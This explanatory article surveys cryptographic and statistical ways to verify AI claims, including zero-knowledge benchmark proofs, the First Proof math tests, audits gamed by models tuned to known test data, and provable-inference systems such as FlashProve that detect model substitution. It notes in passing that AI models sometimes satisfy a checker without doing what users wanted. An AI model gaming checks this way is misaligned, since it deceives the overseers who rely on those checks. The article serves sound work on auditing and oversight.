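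(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Setting A and C to true and B to false makes all three brackets true, which takes a few seconds to check. Three variables have only eight possible combinations, but 300 have about 2 × 10^90. The other puzzle is the discrete logarithm. A small example is to find which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, because 3^4 is 81, or 4 × 17 + 13. For large numbers, finding the power is far harder than checking it. Zhao and colleagues report that the puzzles separate stronger models from weaker ones and that making and checking the proofs is practical.

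These puzzles suit the method because a short, public rule decides whether an answer is right, and a zkSNARK can easily prove that an answer satisfies such a rule. There are also too many possible answers for anyone to try them all. A multiple-choice question would fail because anyone could apply the public rule to each option and find the right one. Publishing the hash of "yes" or "no" has the same weakness. The examiner could keep the rule secret, but then the public would have to trust the answer key again.

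Ordinary questions rarely come with such a rule, though formal mathematics is the most promising exception. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In principle, a company could prove that it has a valid Lean proof without showing it. Somebody would still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original question, and four days after the release nobody had done so for OpenAI's results. Questions about dangerous abilities are further out of reach, because no short formula can decide whether a model's advice would have helped a novice attacker.

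You can show that a formula is satisfiable by producing a solution, but showing that it is unsatisfiable is harder because it takes an argument that rules out every combination of values, and that argument can be enormous. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports on an earlier tool that certifies such arguments in zero knowledge. With 32 gigabytes of memory, the tool certified 220 of 510 examples from a 2002 competition and ran out of memory on the other 290.

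A proof that an answer is correct also doesn't show that the model found it. Ordinary software can solve many satisfiability problems, and people can solve small ones, so a company could produce the same proof without using its model. To rule this out, the company would need either to prove the model's own run as well, which brings back the computational burden that South and colleagues encountered, or to let someone else run the test.

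### Ten encrypted answers

Eleven mathematicians tried a much simpler arrangement in February 2026. One of them, Daniel Spielman, told Scientific American that almost all papers about people using language models came from the companies that make the models, and he thought they read like "a bit of an advertisement." *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from the group's own research, which they had solved without yet publishing the answers. They posted the answers in encrypted form at the same time and planned to reveal them on 13 February, about a week later. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

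The encryption kept the answers from the people and models attempting the questions. It also gave the public some assurance that the mathematicians had answers before they saw anyone else's. However, an encrypted file is not always a binding commitment. With some common encryption methods, a sender who plans ahead can prepare a file that decrypts to different messages under different keys. The mathematicians had little reason to do that, since their answers were proofs that other experts could check.

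Keeping the questions secret beforehand was harder. The group had tested them on models from Google and OpenAI. It had turned off the option that lets the companies train on these conversations, but knew that Google would still keep the data for three days and OpenAI for thirty. The answers had never appeared online or in a talk.

Keeping the answers secret did not make submissions easier to mark. A question can have several correct proofs or valid counterexamples, so a submission that differs from the hidden answer may still be right. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore concluded that a human expert had to judge each submission. They set no formal marking scheme for this pilot and did not consider it a benchmark.

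OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that at least five of them had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI at first thought a sixth was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

The same post discloses how the company obtained the answers. The model was still in training during the week, and staff tried newer versions as they became available. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify some proofs. For some questions, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI said the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

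Choosing among attempts can greatly change a score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of five tries is correct is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If an expert picks the correct attempt, a reader who sees only that attempt will think the model is far more reliable than it is. OpenAI disclosed the selection, but nothing in the arrangement required it to. Even a perfect cryptographic proof that the model wrote the chosen answer would not have revealed the other attempts.

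### The attempts nobody sees

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists selective reporting by developers, alongside contamination of training data, among the main weaknesses of current AI testing. The First Proof organisers responded in their next round by taking developers out of the process and running every test themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch*. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without further help. Thirty experts marked the solutions without knowing which system had produced them, and the organisers published the solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs. They describe the AI systems' independence from human help as "not verified" in the February round and "near-guaranteed" in the June one.

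Together, the four systems tested in June produced passing solutions to seven problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that OpenAI's public model solved four or five and the best system six or seven, depending on how borderline cases are counted. In October, under similar rules and with a penalty for wrong answers, the best system solved nine of ten and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). Each system had one attempt per question, as First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) specifies, so readers can take these scores at face value, which they could not do in February.

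The organisers were able to do this without zero-knowledge proofs because they tested only systems built on publicly available models. Their approach does not extend to a model that a company keeps private, which may be the model a regulator most wants to know about. Scientific American noted that in the February pilot, the companies' internal efforts far outdid their public models. The organisers also sent their problems to the companies' servers and had no proof of which weights produced the answers.

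Outside such controlled tests, the number of attempts is often unreported. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems in the summer of 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. For the larger release in October, Leech and colleagues report that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counted 63% of those results as full solutions. That makes roughly 234 problems fully solved, or 6% of those attempted. This is an extraordinary achievement for mathematics, but estimating how the model would do on the next problem requires knowing how many problems it attempted as well as how many it solved.

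In the methods of South and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues, a proof covers only the test run it describes and reveals nothing about other runs. A developer could therefore train twenty versions of a model, test them all privately and commit only to the one with the best safety score. Some of that version's advantage would probably be luck. If the auditor chooses fresh questions after the commitment, the new score should largely exclude that luck, but a developer that controls publication can still withhold an audit that went badly.

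One author, writing on an internet forum, has proposed a more complete record. The author argues that a company can now change the model behind a product name without outsiders being able to tell. Under the proposal, the company would include a hash of each deployed version in the model's name and make the model's outputs reproducible so that others could replay a test. It would run its published safety tests inside a secure enclave, which would record and sign the complete transcripts. It would also place an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models have overtaken it on every risk the company tracks. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular outputs.

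A complete transcript would stop a company from deleting bad answers from a recorded session, but it would not reveal whether the company had rehearsed on other machines before choosing when to start recording. The escrow would require someone to guard a valuable and possibly dangerous file for years, and someone to decide whether the condition for release had been met. If the copy were released, researchers could repeat the old tests and run others that the company had never thought of or never published.

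## Certificates that held in the audit and failed on fresh data

Few companies will leave a copy of their model in escrow, so customers and regulators have to rely on an audit to predict how the model will behave afterwards. Luck and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) showed that this prediction can be badly wrong even when all the cryptography works.

Their main example is again the insurance company that proves its model's accuracy to an auditor and later proves to each customer that the same model decided their claim. Here the auditor sends the company the test claims and their correct decisions before the company commits to its model. The company saves money whenever it denies a claim, so it would profit from a model that satisfies the auditor but wrongly denies customers' claims.

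Luck and colleagues built models that passed such an audit with over 99% accuracy and then scored under 30% on new records from the same population. The proof was valid, and the certified model was the one in use. The audit missed the problem because the provider knew the audit data before committing to its model.

A model that gets fewer than 30% of yes-or-no decisions right is worse than a coin toss, so no insurer would want it. Another experiment produced a model closer to what a dishonest insurer might want. It denied about as many people as an honest model would on the audit data, but almost everyone on new data. Its accuracy on new data fell only to about 60%, because about 60% of the people in that dataset should have been denied anyway. In a third experiment, men and women received favourable decisions at nearly the same rate in the audit, but their rates differed by nearly 100 percentage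 points on new data.

Most of these models were decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the effect was smaller. On employment data, the networks averaged 88.8% in the audit and 69.8% on new records. None of the experiments used a large language model.

### What the proofs covered

The proofs were sound, but they concerned only the audit records. A company can prove 99% accuracy on a thousand known claims without proving anything about new ones. Requiring it to prove that it followed an approved training procedure would not solve this, because the company also chooses the training data. Two standard statistical tests that compared the training data with the audit data also failed to reveal the problem.

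Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly exposed. Three of the six were exposed as designed. The other three didn't say clearly when the provider first sees the audit data, but their authors suggested using public datasets, which would expose them too. Nicolas Papernot, a co-author of the survey, had also co-written two of the schemes in the first group. Luck and colleagues criticized the schemes' guarantees as narrower than an auditor would need, but did not find that the cryptography in any of them was broken.

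Three schemes held up. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022), the provider commits to its model before seeing the test. The other two rely on checks made while the model is in use. One gives each customer an individual fairness certificate, and *OATH* (2024) checks fairness across the queries customers have sent.

### Commit first, then draw the test

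The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws test records at random from the population the model will serve and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves that the committed model meets the standard on those records.

Liang and colleagues use the same order for language models. Luck and colleagues add a general definition of what a secure audit should achieve and prove that this procedure achieves it for any property that a random sample can measure well enough.

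Under this definition, a company whose model meets the standard across the whole population must pass, except with a small, known probability. If the model falls short across the population by more than a stated margin, the company must fail with high probability, even if it cheats. This requirement is the new one, because the usual definition of soundness covers only the records in the test. As usual, the commitment must be binding and the proof zero-knowledge.

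The same distinction matters in ordinary AI testing. NIST separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". According to ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy measures performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy estimates performance across a broader population of similar questions.

The definition needs a margin because any random sample can be unusually easy or hard. If the commitment is binding, a company with a bad model can pass only if the verifier accepts a false proof or the sample is unusually easy for the model. Luck and colleagues show that the chance of passing is at most about the sum of the probabilities of these two events. The first probability depends on the proof system, and the auditor can reduce the second by testing more records.

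### Ten thousand records for a four-point margin

Suppose the auditor wants the model to make mistakes on at most a fraction t of all claims. It tests n claims and passes the model if the error rate in the sample is no higher than t + δ, where δ is an allowance for luck. Two things can go wrong: a model with a true error rate of t or less may fail, or a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ may pass. The probability of each is at most

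2e^(−2nδ²)

With t = 5%, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the model passes if it makes at most 700 mistakes, which is 7% of the sample. The exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and 2e^(−8) is about 0.0007, so a model with a true error rate above 9% has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. A model with a true error rate between 5% and 9% might pass or fail, so this audit can support a promise of 91% accuracy but not 95%.

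| Records tested | δ | Highest error rate that passes | True error rate the audit guards against | Limit on the chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 7% | above 9% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 7% | above 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 7% | above 9% | 0.07% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 6% | above 7% | 0.07% |

Halving the margin requires four times as many records. The first row shows that a thousand records, the size of most audit sets in the experiments, guarantee almost nothing at this margin, even if the auditor draws them after the commitment.

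The formula is cautious, however, because it has to hold for every possible error rate. When good models make few mistakes, as here, an exact calculation shows that about 2,000 records and a slightly stricter pass mark would give the same assurance. The formula also covers only a single audit. If a company could keep submitting bad models, each one would have a new chance of passing, so the auditor has to count the attempts.

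A fairness certificate, which states a limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates, takes more data because the auditor needs enough records from the smaller group. With 10,000 records from that group and δ = 0.02, the chance of a wrong result is at most 4e^(−8), or about 0.13%, but the margin doubles to eight percentage points. If the group makes up 5% of customers, the auditor needs a random sample of about 200,000 records to get 10,000 from the group, unless they sample each group separately.

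The method cannot check some properties because no sample of test records can reveal them. One is differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any person in its training data. A company can prove that it followed a training procedure designed to protect privacy in this way, but the guarantee also depends on assumptions about the data, which the company supplies. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave open how to make this efficient and secure. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes another way to certify that a model will perform well on new data, also relies on outside authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs to show that the data are genuine.

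### A test set works once

If the auditor reuses the records for the company's next model, the company knows the test before it commits, so the formula no longer applies. Replacing some of the records may not be enough, because certificates in the experiments were misleading even when the company knew only a small fraction of the audit data.

Drawing the records late doesn't help either if they come from a public benchmark, because the company may already know every record in it. A random sample would show only how the model performs on the rest of the benchmark. Even new records may not be independent of the training data. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, a set of principles on the British government's website, tells developers to look for links between training and test data through shared patients, sites and collection methods.

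Reusing test data can inflate scores even if nobody intends to cheat. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly modified models and tested them on the same small dataset. Measured performance rose well above true performance. The FDA says manufacturers still want to reuse test data because good labelled medical data are hard and expensive to collect.

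*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that makes limited reuse of test data safer by restricting what a developer learns from each result. In the FDA's experiments, this kind of method reduced the inflation but made the estimates less certain. It can't help in the kind of zero-knowledge audit described here, because the company receives the records themselves.

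In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried keeping the test hidden from the company. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave on Google's cloud and tested it on prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, none of which any model had ever processed. In their design, the model's owner and the evaluator both check a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software before sending anything, and both approve the code that will run. Citing earlier hardware tests, they estimate that this adds less than 5% to the computation, and they say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

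An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model. Its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and some of its code was closed to inspection. AVERI, the research institute that ran the evaluation with Google, knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement. The evaluators still had to trust Google, though less than if they had sent the prompts to its ordinary service.

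### Who supplies fresh data, and who pays

Kang and colleagues estimated that proving the accuracy of a small image classifier on 14,979 examples would cost $2,495, or about 17 cents each. At that rate, testing 10,000 records would cost about $1,700, and testing 40,000 about $6,700. Proofs for larger models cost more. Liang and colleagues estimated 131 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, so 10,000 proofs made one after another would take about 15 days.

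Running the model can be expensive even without a proof. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a cost of $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, and research finding that the cost of benchmarking the most advanced models is growing by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. A test of 10,000 long tasks may therefore be unaffordable.

For the insurer, getting the correct answers may cost more than producing the proofs. New claims arrive every day, but they go to the company under audit, so the auditor needs another source or a way to check that the company has not chosen which claims to hand over. Someone also has to decide each claim correctly. At ten minutes a claim, 10,000 claims would take one reviewer about 1,700 hours, and the company would need a new test for every update it wanted to certify.

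A public body could spread this expense across many companies. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests AI models on data their developers cannot see (NIST, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that outside researchers and experts can contribute datasets and receive comparisons of leading models in return. If NIST keeps the data hidden, it can reuse them, although developers could still learn something from repeated scores.

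Examiners can also keep writing new questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes tests that are renewed to keep their questions newer than the model's training data. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer to say when those data end. If the developer had published a commitment to the weights, outsiders could instead check that the questions were written after the commitment.

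### When the customers change

Even a perfect audit describes only the population from which the auditor drew its records. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% when it is certified. A year later, a fifth of claims concern a new treatment, and the model gets half of those wrong. Its overall error rate is now 14%, above the 9% limit in the worked example, even though the company has not changed the weights and every proof it sends to customers is still valid.

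*OATH* lets an auditor keep checking a model after it has been certified. The auditor receives commitments to customers' queries and the model's answers, and the company later proves facts about a sample, including that the certified model produced the answers and treated groups fairly. The number of answers to check hardly grows with the number of customers, and the method works on neural networks with tens of millions of parameters. Luck and colleagues point out that it assumes the company, its customers and the auditor do not collude. It also covers only queries that customers have already sent, so it can find unfair treatment only after it has happened.

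Accuracy is harder to monitor this way. An auditor can compare approval rates knowing only the decisions and each customer's group, but to measure accuracy it also needs to know what each decision should have been. For a denied insurance claim, that may not become clear until the customer appeals, and many customers never do.

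## FlashProve and cheaper ways to show which model replied

An audit of one committed set of weights protects only the people whose requests reach that model. Suppose an insurer's certified model makes mistakes on 5% of claims, and the insurer secretly sends a fifth of its claims to a cheaper model that gets 25% wrong. The overall error rate is then 9%, even though the certificate is accurate.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other, less obvious ways providers can save money: switching to smaller models at busy times, using less precise number formats for the weights, shortening conversations and reusing stored answers to similar earlier questions. A customer who sees only the text is unlikely to notice if this happens occasionally. The developer may not know either, because a routing service between it and the customer can swap the model, or an attacker inside the server can alter the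 replies. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that evaluators also cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.

South and colleagues' system lets a customer challenge the provider to prove a reply, but it needed 46 minutes to prove one token from a tiny model. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does the same for a model more than a million times larger. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the proof-software company StarkWare.

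### Commit once, answer now, prove later

FlashProve works in four steps:

1. The provider encodes the model's weights and publishes a commitment to them. It does this once per model.
2. The model answers requests in the ordinary way, and the provider keeps a full record of each one.
3. Later, separate hardware runs a recorded request again through a whole-number version of the model. It records every multiplication, rounding and other operation, then produces a zkSNARK showing that these operations used the committed weights and led to the reply.
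4. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, using the commitment, the request and the reply. The customer never needs the weights.

The proof hides the weights and all the intermediate values, but not the model's architecture. The customer can read the reply before the proof arrives. As 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, this means a customer may act on a malicious reply before discovering that someone tampered with it, and a later proof can't undo a leak.

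A record of one request contains billions of values, and a single wrong one could change the reply. Opening a random sample of the record would almost certainly miss it. FlashProve deals with this by using Reed–Solomon codes, which spread every value across a longer list. In simplified form, the prover treats d numbers as points on a curve described by a polynomial of degree less than d, and extends the curve to 2d points. Two different curves of this kind can meet at no more than d − 1 points, just as two different straight lines can cross only once. Changing even one of the original numbers therefore changes more than half of the longer list. A checker who opens k random positions misses the change with a probability below

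(1/2)^k

After 40 openings, that chance is less than one in a trillion, however long the list is. The system also writes the rules of the calculation (such as "this number is the product of those two") as polynomial equations, so one broken rule shows up almost everywhere the checker might look.

The prover puts the longer lists into Merkle trees, and a hash of what it has already fixed determines which positions it must open. It mixes random values into the lists so that the openings reveal nothing about the weights, but this protection covers only a limited number of openings. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16 million requests, after which the provider needs a new commitment and must convince its customers that the weights have not changed. One graphics processor running continuously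 would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a company using thousands of processors to prove a large share of its traffic could reach it within days.

### Proving only the experts that ran

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning that some of its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks which of them handles each token. In each of these layers, Maverick's router picks one of 128 experts, and one further expert handles every token. Each token therefore passes through only about 17 billion of the model's parameters.

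The model does not run the other experts for that token, so the prover has no calculations from them to record. FlashProve's work therefore grows with the 17 billion active parameters, about 4% of the total. The commitment still has to cover all 400 billion, since any expert may be needed for the next token.

The prover must show that the router chose correctly. Otherwise, a provider could run the committed weights in the wrong combination and get a different answer. FlashProve includes the router's choice in the proof but keeps it secret, because the choice depends on the hidden weights.

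This design also lets the system run on modest equipment. The weights take up about 232 GB, far more than fits on one graphics processor, so the prover keeps them in main memory and loads a few layers at a time onto the graphics processor. Pogorelec reports that one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory is enough if the computer has about 290 GB of main memory.

### Nine seconds a request

On one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used in AI data centres, FlashProve took about 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24 requests, each with a window of 1,024 tokens. That is about 110 tokens a second, or 9.3 seconds per request. Batching greatly reduces the time per request because requests in the same batch share the work of checking the committed weights. A single request proved alone took 58 seconds. Batches of 64 raised the speed only to 123 tokens a second, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic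 Releases FlashProve*, and are unreliable on processors with 80 GB of memory, according to the project's guide.

The commitment took 39 minutes to prepare. A customer downloads about 6.5 MB once, then a proof of 18.78 MB for each request. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one.

VerInf, an open-source system, had already produced proofs for the same model, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The table compares FlashProve and VerInf with Sable, which Solberg released in the same month as FlashProve.

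| | VerInf | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, 17 billion active) | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion, all active) |
| Tokens processed | 1,000 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Hardware | One DGX Spark | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | 9.3 seconds in a batch, 58 alone | 92.5 seconds |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB | 141 MB |
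| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Not compared here | Yes | No |

FlashProve's time per token is more than 5,000 times shorter than VerInf's, partly because it ran on an H100, which is much faster than VerInf's DGX Spark, a desktop machine. Its proofs are also about 5,000 times smaller regardless of hardware, which matters because few customers would download 93.6 GB to check one reply.

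Proving still takes far more processor time than answering. The team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, on eight H100s. Per processor, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM did on the same requests, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. 孙 notes that the comparison covers only the time vLLM spent reading the requests. Writing a reply token by token takes more work, so the ratio should be lower for a real conversation with a long reply.

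At these ratios, a provider that proved every request would need dozens of processors generating proofs for each one serving customers. Proving one request in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to the processor time. If a challenge always exposes a substituted reply, about 300 random challenges are usually enough to catch a provider that substitutes 1% of its replies. At 9.3 seconds each, those proofs would take one H100 about 46 minutes. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, each proof costs less than a cent, so random checks of this kind are already affordable on price alone.

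### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

zkLLM, published in 2024, was the first of these systems to reach models of a useful size. It could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), and checking a product is much easier than computing it. If a prover claims that A × B = C, the checker can pick a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, computing the product in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this check takes 75 million. zkLLM uses *sumcheck*, a protocol from the early 1990s that uses randomness in a similar way and leaves the checker with even less to do.

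Other steps in a language model, such as turning scores into probabilities, are hard to express as multiplication. zkLLM uses a table of allowed inputs and outputs for these steps. The prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table, without revealing where. FlashProve and Sable also use tables for such steps.

Later systems extended the method. ZKTorch, a general compiler from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, breaks many kinds of model into standard operations, proves each with a method suited to it and merges the proofs. DeepProve covers the whole process of answering a prompt, including every token the model generates. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Bing-Jyue Chen of Kang's group explained how researchers had narrowed the gap between proving and running a model over the previous two years. It also describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models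 as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Some of the gain comes from using smaller numbers. Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a fixed prime number. zkLLM uses a prime so large that no value inside a language model could exceed it, but processors handle such large numbers slowly. FlashProve and Sable use smaller primes, of 64 and 31 bits respectively, which processors handle faster.

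With a small prime, two different totals can leave the same remainder, and a proof that compares only remainders would accept the wrong total. The designers therefore have to show that no total can grow large enough for this to happen. In Solberg's example, a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29. Sable's prime is slightly below 2^31, so the sum fits, but not by much. Solberg had to establish a similar limit for every step of the model.

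A September 2026 review rated proofs of this kind as still needing research. FlashProve weakens one reason for that rating, since a customer can now download and check a proof about a 400-billion-parameter model in under a minute on a decent connection, but it does less about the others. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other company plans to deploy it.

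### One token per proof

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt, and confirmed that the committed model gave it the highest score of any possible token. FlashProve therefore checked one output token every 9.3 seconds.

FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply within the window. Checking them all took no measurably longer, because the model calculates a prediction after each token anyway. In that test, it checked about 39 reply tokens a second, or roughly 360 per request. But Solberg points out that this option uses a looser rule than requiring the model's top choice each time. A looser rule accepts more honest replies, but also more replies from a similar model.

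A single matching token is weak evidence of identity, since different models often agree on the next word. If a cheaper substitute agrees with the committed model on seven tokens out of ten, a one-token check exposes a substituted reply only 30% of the time. The number of challenges needed to catch a provider that substitutes 1% of replies then rises from 300 to about 1,000, which one H100 can still handle in less than three hours. However, a customer who checks only the first token can't detect changes to later ones.

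The number format causes more trouble. The test used a version of Maverick whose weights another party had compressed to four bits each, and which FlashProve then converted to calculate only in whole numbers. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers. These have a movable decimal point, and computers round them slightly differently depending on the hardware and how many requests they process together. Solberg reports that the whole-number model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

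An honest provider that served the 16-bit model would therefore fail about 20 to 28 of 300 one-token challenges. If a provider swapped 1% of its replies, a customer could not tell the resulting failures from so many innocent ones. The provider can solve this by serving the whole-number model itself, so that every honest reply matches exactly, but its customers then bear any loss in quality. FlashProve does not measure that loss on standard tests. Solberg did for Sable, and found its whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's top choice matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. So a model can choose different words fairly often and still score about as well, although a benchmark average can hide changes that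 matter to a particular customer.

Song identifies a further problem with honest failures. Whether the provider can produce a proof for a given reply depends on values inside the model that are supposed to stay secret, so over enough requests, the pattern of missing proofs would reveal some information about them.

Three other limits follow from how people use language models:

- **Length.** FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or a page or two of text. Long conversations and large programs are well beyond it.
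- **Random choice.** Many services don't always take the top-scoring token. They draw one at random, with better-scoring tokens more likely to come up, which makes the writing less repetitive. FlashProve doesn't check the draw.
- **Stopping.** If a provider cuts a reply short, the part that remains still passes as a shorter reply.

Sable covers all three. It proves up to 16,384 tokens, checks the stopping rule and makes each random draw from a starting number that the provider doesn't control. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the calculation, and about 20,000 proofs could be enough for an outsider to recover a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models with public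 weights. No system yet combines Sable's coverage with FlashProve's secrecy at this scale.

### What Lean has checked

Anthropic used its model Claude to help build FlashProve. Because it is hard to audit the choices an AI model makes in a large piece of cryptographic software, the team stated and proved the protocol's main security guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) in Lean.

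The team released a prover, a fast verifier written in C++, and a slow verifier written in Lean. Customers would normally use the fast verifier. The team proved that the slow one accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but tests can't cover every possible input, so a customer with a great deal at stake should run the slow one as well.

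The prover has no such guarantee, so people have to audit it in the usual way. This matters more to the provider than to customers. If the verifier is sound, a bug in the prover can't by itself make a customer believe something untrue, but it could leak information about the weights, because the secrecy of a proof depends on the prover adding its random values correctly. A developer whose weights are worth billions of dollars would want to audit the prover carefully before using it.

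Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code that runs may not match. As with the Lean proofs of OpenAI's mathematical results, a person still has to confirm that the formal statements describe what was intended. The release includes a visual tool to help with this.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives similar advice about the many mathematical results that now come with Lean code. The code is an important signal, but if an AI model wrote it, readers should run some tests before relying on it. Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness, and AI models sometimes find ways to satisfy a checker without doing what their users wanted. The FlashProve proofs still deserve attention because they offer more than most cryptographic software does, but these risks mean that outside experts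 should read the Lean statements before a regulator relies on the system.

### Opening random parts of the calculation

The cheaper route gives up on proving the whole calculation. CommitLLM and a set of lightweight proofs published in March 2026 both have the provider commit to a record of its work and open random parts of it. In the lightweight proofs, the steps are as follows:

1. The provider runs the model and records the intermediate values, from the input through each layer to the output.
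2. It puts the values into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. A random choice, made after the root is fixed, selects one or more paths leading from the output back to the input.
4. The provider opens the few values along those paths, with the hashes that tie them to the root, and the checker tests whether they fit together.

Hashing is fast and the provider opens very little of the committed data, so producing a proof takes milliseconds, while full cryptographic proofs take minutes. The proofs are somewhat larger, however. Experiments on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B indicated that common models have the statistical properties the method needs.

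This method gives a much weaker guarantee for any single reply. FlashProve's codes make one false value show up almost everywhere, but with this method the false value stays in one place, so a path that doesn't pass near it may reveal nothing. Swapping the whole model for another is easier to catch because it changes most of the values.

Repeating a weak check makes it more likely to catch a provider that substitutes replies. Suppose one check has a 5% chance of exposing a substituted reply, and the provider substitutes 1% of replies. Each random check then has one chance in 2,000 of catching a substitution, and about 6,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. At FlashProve's speed, 6,000 proofs would take more than 15 hours, compared with less than a minute at a few milliseconds each.

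Penalties also help. If a provider saves one cent by substituting a reply and has a one in a thousand chance of being caught, a fine of more than $10 for each substitution caught makes substitution unprofitable. This reasoning suits a company that cuts costs on millions of requests, but it is much less reassuring when a single reply could do serious harm or when the culprit is an attacker who will never pay the fine.

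Opening a value reveals it. This is harmless if the model's weights are public and the customer's text stays private. A company with secret weights would have to limit what it opens or show the values only to an auditor it trusts.

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to combine random checks with zero knowledge. It leaves the provider's ordinary floating-point service unchanged, records values as the model runs and later proves only randomly chosen blocks of the calculation. Each check starts from the inputs the provider recorded for that block and allows a stated margin for rounding, so small differences don't build up from layer to layer. This would remove the need for a separate whole-number model.

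The guarantee applies only to cheating above a public threshold. A provider that did more than a fraction σ of the work wrongly would escape k random checks with a probability of at most (1 − σ)^k. Because the provider computes the random choice itself, by hashing its commitment, it could in principle prepare many versions and submit the one with the luckiest draw. Song allows for 2^64 such attempts and still wants the chance of success to be below 2^−40, about one in a trillion. This calls for many more checks than a single attempt would. The system draws them from three separate pools:

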